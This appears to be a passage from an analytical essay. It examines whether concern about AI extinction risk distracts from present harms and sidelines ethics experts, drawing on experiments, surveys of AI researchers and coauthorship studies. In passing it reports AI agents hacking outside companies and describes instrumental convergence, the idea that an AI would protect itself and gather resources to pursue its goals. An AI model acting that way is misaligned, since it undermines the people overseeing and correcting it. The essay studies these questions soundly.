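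*Big bang, low bar*, a reply to *Nature*, argues that the worse an outcome would be, the lower its probability must be before people can safely ignore it. That is a good reason to study extinction, but studying it could still take attention from other harms.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the argument on ordinary people in three online experiments in 2024, which they reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They recruited 10,800 participants, 9,300 in the United States and the rest in Britain. Each treatment group saw five news headlines with short introductions. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third about AI's benefits. A control group saw no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT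 rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the answers.

Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter. As expected, the headlines about extinction raised ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They didn't lower the matching ratings for present harms, which also rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment. In every group, participants thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

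In the second experiment, however, people who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter less, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. This result narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests. The researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and without the correction about three would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance even if no headline had any effect. The third experiment, with 4,800 participants, found a small change in the opposite direction that could easily be chance. The drop in the second experiment was probably chance too.

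The experiments are good evidence that a few frightening headlines don't make people stop caring about bias. But participants could give both bias and existential risk the highest rating, whereas newspapers have limited space and parliaments have limited time. Reading five headlines in one session also can't reproduce the effect of years of coverage. The University of Zurich quotes Hoes as saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present problems, which is a more careful claim than the paper's title.

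### The argument's premises

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set the argument out formally. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- it increases hype and investment in AI
- it lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for regulating themselves
- it lets companies frame public discussion around future risks
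- it leads politicians to focus legislation on AI systems that don't exist yet

The second premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts people from the real harms AI causes today. The conclusion follows from the two premises, so the dispute is over whether they are true.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt all four effects. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT explains both the investment and the fear. Executives dominate policy discussions in many industries, including tobacco and energy, where they usually play down risks. Companies still respond to present harms that damage their brands. In 2024, Google withdrew an image generator that produced historically inaccurate pictures. Politicians also still legislate on present harms. In September 2024, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the California bill aimed at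 catastrophes, and signed several bills on deepfakes.

They dispute the second premise, arguing that attention isn't fixed. Worry about extinction may lead people to ask what else could go wrong with AI, and searches for AI ethics held steady or increased while the extinction debate grew. They accept that some distraction could occur. For example, a regulator worried about bias might make companies clean their training data, which might do nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

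Risto Uuk, one of the paper's seven authors, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, so he has a stake in the answer. The paper gives this affiliation on its first page. The other six authors list universities, a business school and a military academy in Belgium, Poland and the Netherlands. Readers can check the argument themselves, and most of it holds up.

Its main weakness is that examples of attention to present harms don't show how much attention those harms would have received if existential risk had received less. Newsom might have signed more bills if his staff hadn't spent months on SB 1047. The paper also answers the point about executives by noting that many academics and politicians signed the Center for AI Safety's statement. But those signatories were much less prominent in the coverage, as CNN's newsletter shows.

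### Are institutions distracted?

AlgorithmWatch's version of the argument holds up best against the Zurich experiments because it is about institutions rather than individuals. Its position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), accepts that work on present and future risks could in theory support each other. But it argues that this no longer holds once an institution adopts longtermist arithmetic, because no present harm can then outweigh even a 1% chance of extinction, and money, jobs and policy posts will go to preventing extinction. A grant committee that ranks causes this way has to fund one first, even though a citizen can worry about both at once.

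As evidence, they cite the $336 million that Open Philanthropy had directed to AI safety. They also note that its technology fellowship placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, before Heinrich joined Schumer's small group on AI policy. In job advertisements from Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2025, they found substantial hiring for work on speculative scenarios and fewer research posts on AI's effects on society.

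These examples show that insiders have money and access, but they are weaker evidence that other work suffered. Most of the $336 million came from donors who chose AI safety because of their philosophy and might otherwise have given the money to malaria nets or pandemic research, not AI ethics. Heinrich's group later recommended billions for research but no licences for powerful models. The job advertisements cover only two companies at one point in time.

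Effective altruists also don't follow the arithmetic as strictly as Loi and colleagues suggest. If they did, they would have stopped funding global health years ago, but it received more of the movement's money than AI until at least 2024. The paper also argues that longtermist ethics suits companies because distant risks don't threaten their profits. But OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, evidently because they thought it threatened their profits.

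The paper is more persuasive about which disasters longtermists choose to study. Human rights violations could weaken democracy, and weak democracies could fail to cooperate against a later threat to everyone. Loi and colleagues think this path to collapse is about as plausible as a misaligned AI, but it gets less attention because it is harder to model. They admit that nobody has yet shown how common this bias is.

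Lawmakers, at least, are still addressing present harms. The European Union's AI Act, adopted less than a year after von der Leyen's speech, places some duties on makers of the most powerful models, but much more of it concerns uses such as hiring, credit and policing. The US Congress passed a law in 2025 that requires websites to remove sexual deepfakes, but it has not passed any proposal to license powerful models.

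International meetings have less room for several subjects. The 2023 summit at Bletchley Park concentrated on the most advanced models. Swoboda and colleagues defend this focus by comparing the meeting to climate summits, which deal with global warming rather than habitat loss. The comparison is imperfect because biased software and deepfakes also cross borders.

The best example of an institution setting aside a present harm is Britain's AI institute, which left work on bias to others in 2025. But ministers wanted it to concentrate on crime and national security, so concern about extinction wasn't the only reason for the change.

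## Is outside expertise sidelined?

Critics who say that effective altruists have sidelined other experts sometimes mean that someone refused an expert a grant or a seat on a panel, or that AI safety researchers don't read the expert's work or write papers with her. At other times they mean something like an institution redefining its job, as Britain's AI institute did in 2025 when it left work on bias to others. That change barred no one from a meeting, but it left people who study bias with less to offer the institute.

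Critics' most carefully argued complaint is that what people count as the problem has changed. This is harder to measure than who was invited or funded, which guest lists and grant decisions can show, or who works with whom, which lists of co-authors can show.

### What counts as a safety problem

The pause letter of March 2023 opens with the claim that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks. The first work it cites in support is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and two colleagues. They argued that a language model strings together likely sequences of words without understanding them, as a parrot might. They also warned that people mistake its output for the work of a mind.

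Three days after the letter appeared, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) rejected its account of the danger in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They supported some of its proposals, such as watermarks that identify AI-generated media, and noted that they had made the same proposals in 2021. But they thought talk of "powerful digital minds" shifts responsibility from the companies that build AI systems to the systems themselves. They also said the letter did not address three harms that were already happening: the exploitation of workers and theft of data, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands.

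That last charge goes too far. The letter mentions propaganda and objects to leaving decisions about AI to unelected technology leaders, an objection that Gebru and colleagues quote with approval. But it presents these mostly as future dangers.

The Future of Life Institute evidently knew of these researchers, since its letter cited them first, but they complain that it used their paper to support a claim they reject. Counting citations would miss this kind of sidelining. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, their co-author Margaret Mitchell objects that the letter takes questionable ideas for granted and promotes priorities that suit the institute's supporters.

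Gebru and colleagues also want people without academic posts to have a say, including gig workers, artists whose work companies have copied, and workers who develop post-traumatic stress from filtering AI outputs. They don't trust academics to decide either, describing them as "largely financially beholden to Silicon Valley", so a panel of professors drawn equally from AI safety and AI ethics wouldn't satisfy them.

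*AI safety on whose terms?*, a 2023 editorial in *Science* by Lazar and Nelson, makes a more moderate case. Alondra Nelson, a sociologist, had recently run the White House's science office. She and Lazar call for a "sociotechnical" approach, which studies an AI system together with the people and institutions that use it. Suppose a hospital buys a program that predicts which patients need urgent care. The program might pass every laboratory test and still cause deaths because overworked nurses trust it when they shouldn't. A sociologist watching the ward might notice that problem, which an engineer would miss by testing only the program.

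Lazar and Nelson note that the big AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from existing systems. The timing may suggest that one displaced the other, but technology companies were laying off all kinds of staff in 2022 and 2023. OpenAI also later dissolved its superintelligence team, so working on distant risks doesn't seem to protect a team from cuts.

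Who counts as an expert depends partly on what "safety" means. *What Is AI Safety?* considers simply defining the field as research that aims to prevent or reduce harms caused by AI systems. But the paper finds that safety researchers and organisations tend to describe their goal as preventing catastrophes caused by future systems, which leaves out work on bias.

Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* finds a similar contrast between two government texts. The White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* treated discrimination and bias as safety matters, while SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, used "safety" mainly to refer to disasters. Insiders played some part in this change, since the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm co-sponsored the bill. But a legislature can still address discrimination in another law under another name. The narrower meaning does more damage when there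 is only one fund or institute for "safety".

### The TESCREAL bundle

Gebru and Torres think the framing goes wrong when people accept AGI as a goal, before anyone mentions safety. According to Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, they coined the acronym TESCREAL while Torres was curating a series on eugenics for the site. It stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four are, roughly, hopes that technology will take people beyond their present bodies, minds or planet.

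DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* introduces a 2024 paper in which Gebru and Torres argue that AGI can't be tested for safety because it has no agreed definition. Someone who builds a bridge or a translation program knows what it is for and can test whether it does that safely, but nobody can list the tests AGI would have to pass. Gebru and Torres argue that so many companies want to build it because of values that descend from the twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics movement, which ranked people by supposed intelligence and hoped to breed better ones. In their view, the movement's prejudices survive among people building AGI, who use the language of safety and of benefiting humanity to avoid accountability. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead.

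If they are right, experts on discrimination can't get a fair hearing in a debate about how to build AGI safely, because their useful advice is that nobody should build it.

The engineering argument is stronger than the historical one and doesn't depend on it. Testers can check a general system for particular dangers, such as the ability to hack a company's network, so the argument needs qualifying. But a system that passes a hundred such tests could still fail in a way nobody thought to test, and many alignment researchers say much the same. The historical argument appeared in the same special issue as the study by Ahmed and colleagues. Contributors to that issue reviewed one another's papers, so the argument got a gentler review than it might have had elsewhere.

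Ozy Brennan, writing in Asterisk, accepts that the label has some basis. People who argue about AI in Silicon Valley often share assumptions that outsiders would find odd, for example that human minds aren't special and that beings descended from humanity can and should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections, though that shared belief doesn't predict how an American will vote. Similarly, Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely, while Andreessen thinks that people who delay AI are responsible for deaths. Brennan adds that Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research, which puts Torres closer to Yudkowsky than Andreessen is on the most important policy question.

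### Who gets into the room

The best-known complaint about pressure on critics comes from two researchers who were already working in the field. When Cremer and Kemp published *Democratising Risk* in December 2021, Cremer worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford and Kemp at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. They criticised the "techno-utopian approach", which combines transhumanism, longtermism and total utilitarianism. They argued that it ties the study of extinction to a moral outlook few people share and neglects what other fields know about disasters.

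Cremer and Kemp thought that existential-risk researchers listed hazards such as AI and engineered viruses one by one, and paid too little attention to what makes societies vulnerable to all of them. Earthquake researchers, by contrast, also study how people build their houses and how many live near the fault, because both affect the number of deaths. Cremer and Kemp also argued that a field concerned with everyone's survival should let many more kinds of people help decide which risks to take.

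Cremer wrote on the EA Forum that she and Kemp had lost sleep, friends, collaborators and mentors over the paper. By her account, some readers accused them of poor scholarship and bad intentions. Some told them that the community welcomed criticism and then tried to stop them from publishing, mainly because they feared the paper would offend funders. Others, she said, disagreed politely and helped to improve it.

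This is one side's account of private conversations, but it is specific, and the authors had little to gain by inventing it. It shows colleagues pressuring critics, which is different from a funder turning them down. The pressure failed, since the paper came out and Kemp still works at Cambridge, but similar pressure may have silenced others.

No one has shown that effective altruism had anything to do with the expulsions of experts that got the most attention. Gebru and Mitchell led Google's ethical AI team when they were working on the Stochastic Parrots paper. Google objected to the paper, and both had left the company by early 2021. They say Google fired them, while Google says that Gebru resigned and that Mitchell broke its rules on handling documents. Google was developing its own language models, so it had a commercial reason to dislike a paper about their dangers.

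Bristow and colleagues collect the grievances that ethics researchers and safety researchers have against each other. Ethics researchers say that safety researchers ignore their expertise and dismiss discrimination as a political "pet issue". They also say that companies which penalised them for raising concerns now at least say they take the fear of uncontrollable AI seriously. Safety researchers say that critics call their work a fetish or a pseudo-religion instead of answering it, and that raising the subject in good faith has harmed them socially and professionally.

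Both sets of complaints can be true because the camps have had power in different places. Safety researchers have had the larger private donors, but most academics long treated alignment as a fringe subject. A young researcher might therefore find safety researchers in charge of the fellowships and the other camp in charge of the sociology department.

The evidence from official meetings is mixed. Before the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, more than 100 trade unions, campaign groups and individuals complained to Sunak that it was marginalising the people most affected by AI. The guests did include the AI Now Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which both study AI's present effects on society, but other people had already chosen the summit's subject.

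### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley commissioned a scientific report on the risks of advanced AI, chaired by Bengio. The first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* came out in January 2025. Later that year, the paper *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* argued that the report concentrates on technical control and existential risk and largely neglects bias and fairness.

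The list of contributors, which the same paper reproduces among its references, makes this hard to believe. The writers include Deborah Raji, known for exposing racial and gender bias in facial recognition, Emma Strubell, who studies AI's energy use, and Sayash Kapoor, a prominent critic of AI hype. Nelson, who had asked on whose terms governments would define safety, advised on the report, as did Narayanan. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan had argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) that the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology. The report has sections on bias, privacy, jobs and the environment, as well as one on loss of control.

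Insiders also took part. One of the writers, Ben Garfinkel, ran the Centre for the Governance of AI, which Open Philanthropy had funded, and another, Mantas Mazeika, worked at the Center for AI Safety. None of the four people who wrote the Stochastic Parrots statement is on the list, perhaps because nobody asked them or they declined. Advisers can also comment on a draft without having much control over it. Still, this was the most prominent international document on the subject, and well-known critics of the focus on extinction helped write it.

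### Where are the social scientists?

Bareis and colleagues looked for outside expertise in the academic literature on AI existential risk and found very little. In September 2024 they searched two large databases of peer-reviewed work, Scopus and Web of Science, for papers that mention AI together with terms such as "existential risk" or "human extinction". They found 233 entries, of which 45 were duplicates. They read the abstracts of the remaining 188 and kept 110, then read those papers in full and kept 81. At least two of the three researchers read each paper.

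Almost none of the 81 papers discussed what AI development depends on, such as investment, computer chips, electricity and politics. Most authors treated AI as something that grows more capable by itself. Bareis and colleagues attribute this to the field's reliance on computer scientists, engineers and a few analytical philosophers. They mention a handful of exceptions, including a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, who argues that limits on hardware and research productivity would slow any runaway improvement in AI.

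They didn't count the papers by discipline, so "scarce" is their impression, not a measurement. Their method also makes some scarcity likely, because they searched only for papers that use the vocabulary of the extinction debate and then dropped any that didn't focus on existential risk. A political scientist who writes about the power of AI companies without mentioning extinction would not appear. They concede that critics "seem to publish elsewhere".

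Much of the work on chips and electricity also appears outside the journals that Bareis and colleagues searched. Epoch AI, for instance, publishes detailed estimates of whether the supply of power and chips will limit AI's growth, but mostly in reports on its own website. People who fear AI catastrophe do think about material limits, but they rarely write about them in those journals.

The study can't show exclusion, because it covers only published papers. Evidence of exclusion would have to come from papers that editors rejected or that social scientists decided not to write. These journals have sometimes published critics. One of the 81 papers dismisses longtermism as "utter folly". Another is an early article by Torres, which Bareis and colleagues quote as an example of fear that AGI might emerge suddenly.

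### Are Musk, Thiel, Andreessen and Altman longtermists?

Bareis and colleagues are less careful about who is responsible. They write that Musk, Thiel, Andreessen, Altman, Bostrom and Ord "stem from the Longtermist movement".

That is accurate for Bostrom and Ord, who developed many of longtermism's central ideas. It is partly accurate for Musk, who recommended MacAskill's book on longtermism in 2022 as "a close match for my philosophy" but was already warning about AI in 2014, about three years before anyone used the word "longtermism" for this view. Thiel was an early donor to the Singularity Institute but later turned against its ideas. In lectures in 2025, he gave Yudkowsky as an example of what a modern Antichrist might be like. Altman has warned of extinction for years without joining the movement.

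Andreessen is on the other side. His 2023 *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* lists "existential risk" among the slogans of a campaign against technology. The list also includes "tech ethics" and "trust and safety", so he objects to Gebru's field as well as Yudkowsky's.

The mistake also affects conclusions about politics, because if every rich man with strong views about AI counts as a longtermist, longtermists will seem to control the debate whichever side is winning. Bareis and colleagues write that ties between Thiel, Andreessen and Vice President JD Vance helped move the existential-risk agenda to the centre of American policymaking. But Vance told an international summit in Paris in February 2025 that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and his administration now campaigns against effective altruists by name.

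### Who writes papers with whom

*Mind the Gap!*, by Dani Roytburg of Carnegie Mellon University and Beck Miller of Emory University, is the largest measurement of the divide. They began with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They kept papers that contained at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then used a Google language model to discard those whose main topic was neither safety nor ethics. That left 6,442 papers.

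A paper counted as safety if it had only safety keywords, as ethics if it had only ethics keywords, and as mixed if it had both. Authors were labeled the same way, based on their papers.

| | Safety only | Ethics only | Mixed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 2,874 | 2,959 | 609 | 6,442 |
| Authors with two or more papers | 1,233 | 1,003 | 2,328 | 4,564 |

Roytburg and Miller then measured homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves. They found that 83.1% of co-author ties joined two people from the same camp.

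To judge that number, one has to know what it would be if the camps made no difference. Safety authors are 55.1% of the 2,236 specialists and ethics authors 44.9%. If all of them chose their partners at random, the chance that a tie joined two people from the same camp would be

0.551² + 0.449² ≈ 0.505

or about 50%. Ties between the camps would then make up roughly half of the total, but they make up only 17%. Safety and ethics researchers therefore seem to work together about a third as often as chance would predict.

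But this comparison exaggerates the divide, because co-authors get their labels partly from the same papers. If two people write a safety paper together, it counts towards a safety label for both, even if they would have worked with anyone. Co-authors would therefore match more than half the time even in a field with no camps. Roytburg and Miller checked their result by shuffling the labels at random, which doesn't remove this effect. A better check would label each co-author using only the papers they wrote without the other.

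Taken literally, Roytburg and Miller's definitions rule out ties between the camps. Someone with only safety papers can't have co-written a paper with someone who has only ethics papers, because the joint paper would count as both. Since 17% of the ties are between the camps, they must have sorted authors more loosely at this step, perhaps by placing people who had written both kinds of paper in the camp they leaned towards, but they don't explain how. The figure for random mixing would stay close to 50% as long as the two camps were of similar size.

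More encouragingly, the table shows that 51% of authors with two or more papers were mixed, meaning they had published in both vocabularies. If each of them had written exactly two papers on topics drawn at random from the 6,442, about 59% would have been mixed, and authors with more papers would have been mixed more often still. So researchers specialise, but far from completely. Authors can also easily count as mixed, because "AI transparency" is on the safety list and "transparency" is on the ethics list, so a single phrase could put a paper in both.

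Roytburg and Miller also counted how many steps separate one author from another through shared co-authors. A safety author can be linked to an ethics author within five steps in 16.9% of cases, compared with 21.5% if the labels were random. The figure is 23.6% for two safety authors and 15.0% for two ethics authors, so by this measure ethics researchers are slightly closer to safety researchers than to one another. Ethics seems to consist of many small groups, which may find it harder than safety researchers do to organise a campaign or a large grant application.

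They also find that the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the camps. They take this to mean that contact between safety and ethics depends on very few people. But many research networks depend on a few prolific authors, and the figure is still 52.9% when the labels are assigned at random, so most of this dependence has nothing to do with the divide.

We can't tell from these figures who is avoiding whom, or whether anyone is. The pattern would look the same if safety researchers avoided ethicists, if ethicists refused to work with safety researchers, or if the two groups had never needed each other's help. The safety camp here also isn't a proxy for effective altruism. Its keywords include "validation", "human feedback" and "AI robustness", which are ordinary engineering terms, and many of its authors probably have no tie to the movement.

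### Engineers, ethicists and joint projects

*AI Safety for Everyone* offers the best evidence that the field of AI safety is wider than the effective altruism movement. Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh selected 383 papers on AI safety from about 2,800 and sorted them into eight types of risk. The largest group deals with failures caused by noisy data and unusual inputs, such as an image classifier failing on a blurred picture. The few papers about existential risk are in the smallest group, which covers undesirable behaviour by AI systems.

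Kasirzadeh also bases a complaint on this finding, arguing in Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* that a narrow focus on extinction sidelines the engineers who are already fixing unreliable systems. These engineers publish plenty of papers, so nobody has shut them out of research, but they lack public recognition. For example, when a minister asks to meet an AI safety expert, an official may not think of someone who keeps classifiers from failing on blurred pictures.

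The research agendas show signs of converging. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares 1,770 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with 1,780 safety papers. Most of the safety papers come from 35 organisations and from individual researchers. The organisations include MIRI, Redwood Research and Bostrom's former institute, so this sample is closer to effective altruism than Roytburg and Miller's.

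They used software to turn each title and abstract into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured how similar the lists were. The two sets of papers have become more alike over the years, mainly because safety papers have moved towards ethics papers. If insiders were imposing their agenda, one would expect ethics papers to have moved towards safety papers instead. Both groups now study how to explain what a model does, how to stop people from misusing it and how to tell whether a benchmark measures anything useful.

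Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools may have made all papers sound more alike. Chatbots probably contributed too, by giving both camps the same systems to study. People can also work on the same problem without reading each other's work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe "compartmentalized coexistence", in which the camps attend the same conferences, talk past one another and rediscover each other's ideas without citing them.

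Some people have tried to bring safety and ethics researchers together. Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024) describes a meeting of the two groups that Lazar helped to organise in November 2023, two weeks after the Bletchley summit. According to Stanford's McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, he concluded that setting goals such as "safety" requires both deep technical work and an equally good understanding of incentives and power. *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* builds on the same idea and proposes topics on which the two camps' hopes for AI overlap.

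There is now also a professional body for both camps, the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. Roytburg and Miller addressed their paper to its members and praised the association for bringing safety and ethics together, but noted that its call for papers still tends to put them in separate tracks.

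## Do people without ties to the movement share the worry?

More than half of the AI researchers in a recent survey want to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI (Sandle, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, 2026). Effective altruists are probably too few to account for that majority. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues found 165,226 people who had written AI papers since 2020 (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026). That is about 16 times the number of people who used the Centre for Effective Altruism's programmes more than once or twice in 2025, and many of those users don't work on AI.

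But a researcher can want a slowdown because of job losses or deepfakes, without expecting AI to kill anyone. Surveys of experts also rarely ask about ties to effective altruism, so the best evidence comes from groups that are unlikely to have many such ties.

### Which dangers experts put first

Experts spread their answers widely when they can choose among many dangers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, in which experts give their views over several rounds and can revise them after seeing what others said. The 272 participants each chose the three risks, out of 24, that worried them most for the years 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks were the most common choice, picked by 26.8% of participants, followed by the centralisation of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). Even the top risk got only about twice the 12.5% expected if everyone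 had chosen at random.

The five-year horizon probably reduced the number who chose loss of control, since an expert who expected it in 2040 had no reason to pick it. MIT Sloan reports that the experts still rated catastrophic risks far above standard thresholds for tolerable risk. The study has a financial tie to the movement, because Open Philanthropy gave MIT a large grant in 2022 for the group that led it.

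National security officials are a useful comparison, since most of them built their careers in defence or diplomacy. In the spring of 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, surveyed 111 people who work on national security. In *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, IST reports that 61% of them put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the highest chance they would accept to keep America's lead in AI. They answered before AI agents hacked outside companies that summer.

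According to IST's *AI and the Future of National Security*, 47% of survey respondents had worked in the Defense Department and 36% in the State Department. But 93% had already dealt with AI policy, risk or strategy, so the survey provides little evidence about officials who have never given AI much thought.

### Three percent or five percent?

People on each side of the debate have a favourite survey of AI researchers. Those who worry about extinction usually cite one led by Katja Grace. She explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that her research group wrote in 2023 to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 answered. One question asked how likely AI is to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* gives the mean as 16.2%, which is higher than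 the median because a minority gave very high numbers. In the journal version of the survey, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. Grace ran the survey again in 2024, but in October 2025 she described those results as "coming soon".

Sceptics prefer the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London. In the summer of 2024 they asked AI researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% named existential risk, and another 4% named alignment and control. More named malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%) or misinformation (8.8%). The team concludes that researchers mostly see AI as a normal technology and worry about how people will use it.

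Both results can be true. A parent might think a child has a 5% chance of one day being in a serious car accident and still worry more about the child's exams. But if half of AI researchers really believed there was at least a 5% chance of something as bad as extinction, more than 3% would probably name it as their greatest worry. Perhaps many of them gave a number without thinking hard about it.

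Although the London survey was published in 2026, the researchers answered it before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before responding (Tech Brew, 2025). Even then, four in ten opposed developing AI as fast as possible, and 29% were in favour.

### The objections to Grace's survey

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected the main complaints about the survey in early 2024. Effective altruists fund AI Impacts, including through Open Philanthropy, and some researchers suspected that this had influenced the questions. Grace replies that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone. She also spent about $100,000 paying respondents $50 each to attract people who didn't already care about the subject. The funding is a good reason to check the survey carefully, especially the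 wording and the response rate, where any bias would show.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, declined an invitation to take the survey after reading the questions. He thought many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective. Some asked people to assume that machines will one day outperform humans at every task. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part and regretted it, because the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen.

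Grace answers that she tested several wordings and the medians were always 5% or 10%, so no single phrase produced the result. But the numbers are rough. The median was 10% for the version about humans losing control of AI and 5% for the version about AI causing extinction in any way. Extinction through loss of control can't be the more likely of the two, because it is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. Different people answered the two versions, which may explain the contradiction.

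Grace concedes that it's unclear what respondents had in mind. Some may have been thinking of humans permanently losing power but staying alive. Headlines that researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity therefore overstated the result.

The survey's response rate was about 15%, so people who worry about AI might have been more likely to answer. Grace has good evidence that they didn't produce the 5% median. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and about 10% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the effects of smarter-than-human machines. Among respondents who had given the subject little or very little thought, the median was also 5%.

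Refusals like Dietterich's are harder to rule out. A tiny informal poll suggested that about 10% of nonrespondents skipped the survey because of their opinions, though Grace doubts the share is that high. Margaret Mitchell, who used to co-lead Google's ethical AI team, ignored her invitation because she doesn't do extra work for strangers. She also objected that the survey left out the main conferences on AI ethics, whose authors would probably have given lower numbers.

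Even if all of the roughly 17,000 people who didn't answer think the risk is zero, about 1,400 published AI researchers still put it at 5% or more. This shows that the worry extends well beyond effective altruism, but we can't tell from it what a typical AI researcher thinks.

The London survey has a lower response rate. The team reports 7.6%, but this counts everyone who started the survey. They used 4,260 answers from 99,516 invitations, or 4.3%, which is close to the 4% that Grace gives in her own defence.

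### Are experts more worried than voters?

*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 120 machine-learning researchers and 400 registered US voters about 18 AI risks. Voters thought the risks were both more likely and more harmful than the researchers did, and more of them wanted AI development to slow down. If experts were spreading the fear to everyone else, one would expect the researchers to be more worried than the voters. Both groups considered existential risks less likely than economic or ethical ones, but more damaging.

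The comparison is weak because few experts responded. The team emailed 8,000 researchers and got 120 responses, a rate of 1.5%. Three of the nine authors work for Rethink Priorities, which also runs the survey of effective altruists, so this is also an insider study. But its results don't obviously favor the insiders' view, since the experts were less worried than the public.

### Does learning the arguments make people worry?

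*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of how worried experts were and how well they knew the ideas of AI safety. Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 replied. Of these, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate such risks. The two figures add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both. The two views are compatible, because a danger can be exaggerated and still deserve attention from the people who build the technology.

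Field worked on the study at a Cambridge fellowship for AI safety researchers, which also supplied most of the safety researchers in the sample. The safety researchers' average scores are all whole numbers divided by seven, which suggests that there were only seven of them. Excluding them would lower the main result only slightly, from 77% to about 75%.

Most respondents knew little about AI safety concepts. 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard of it. This is the idea that protecting itself and acquiring resources would help an AI system achieve almost any goal. The respondents who knew the least were also the least worried. Field concludes that safety researchers should begin by explaining their basic concepts.

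This pattern would appear if the arguments persuade people who hear them, but also if they persuade nobody, because people who are already worried read about AI safety and learn its vocabulary, while people who find the subject silly don't bother. Field's test also partly measures closeness to the community. One of its four safety terms, "coherent extrapolated volition", is Yudkowsky's name for what humanity would want if it knew more and thought better, and few people come across it outside the movement's circles.

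There is some evidence that people who are already worried seek out the arguments. The audience at the Harvard event described earlier put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at about 50% before it began, ten times the median in Grace's survey. Grace also found that researchers who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave only somewhat higher estimates than those who had thought little about them.

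In a study published in 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute had eleven people who worried about AI and eleven sceptics spend weeks reading and discussing each other's arguments. At the end, the worried group still put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at about 20%, and the sceptics put it at about 0.1%. Both groups had firm views before they started, though, so newcomers may be easier to persuade.

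To find out whether the arguments change people's views, researchers need to choose at random who hears them. Field randomly gave each participant one of four short texts, including an excerpt from Joy's *Wired* essay and a news story that didn't mention extinction. Fewer than 30 people read each text, so only a very large effect would have been visible. Someone could instead offer a reading course to several hundred AI researchers, admit a random half of the applicants, and ask all the applicants for their views a year later.

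The four surveys of AI researchers with known response rates compare as follows.

| Survey | Invitations | Answers used | Share | Ties to effective altruism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O’Donovan and colleagues | 99,516 | 4,260 | 4.3% | None apparent |
| Field | 1,090 | 111 | 10% | AI safety fellowship |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues | 8,000 | 120 | 1.5% | Three authors at Rethink Priorities |
| AI Impacts | About 20,000 | 2,778 | About 15% | Funding |

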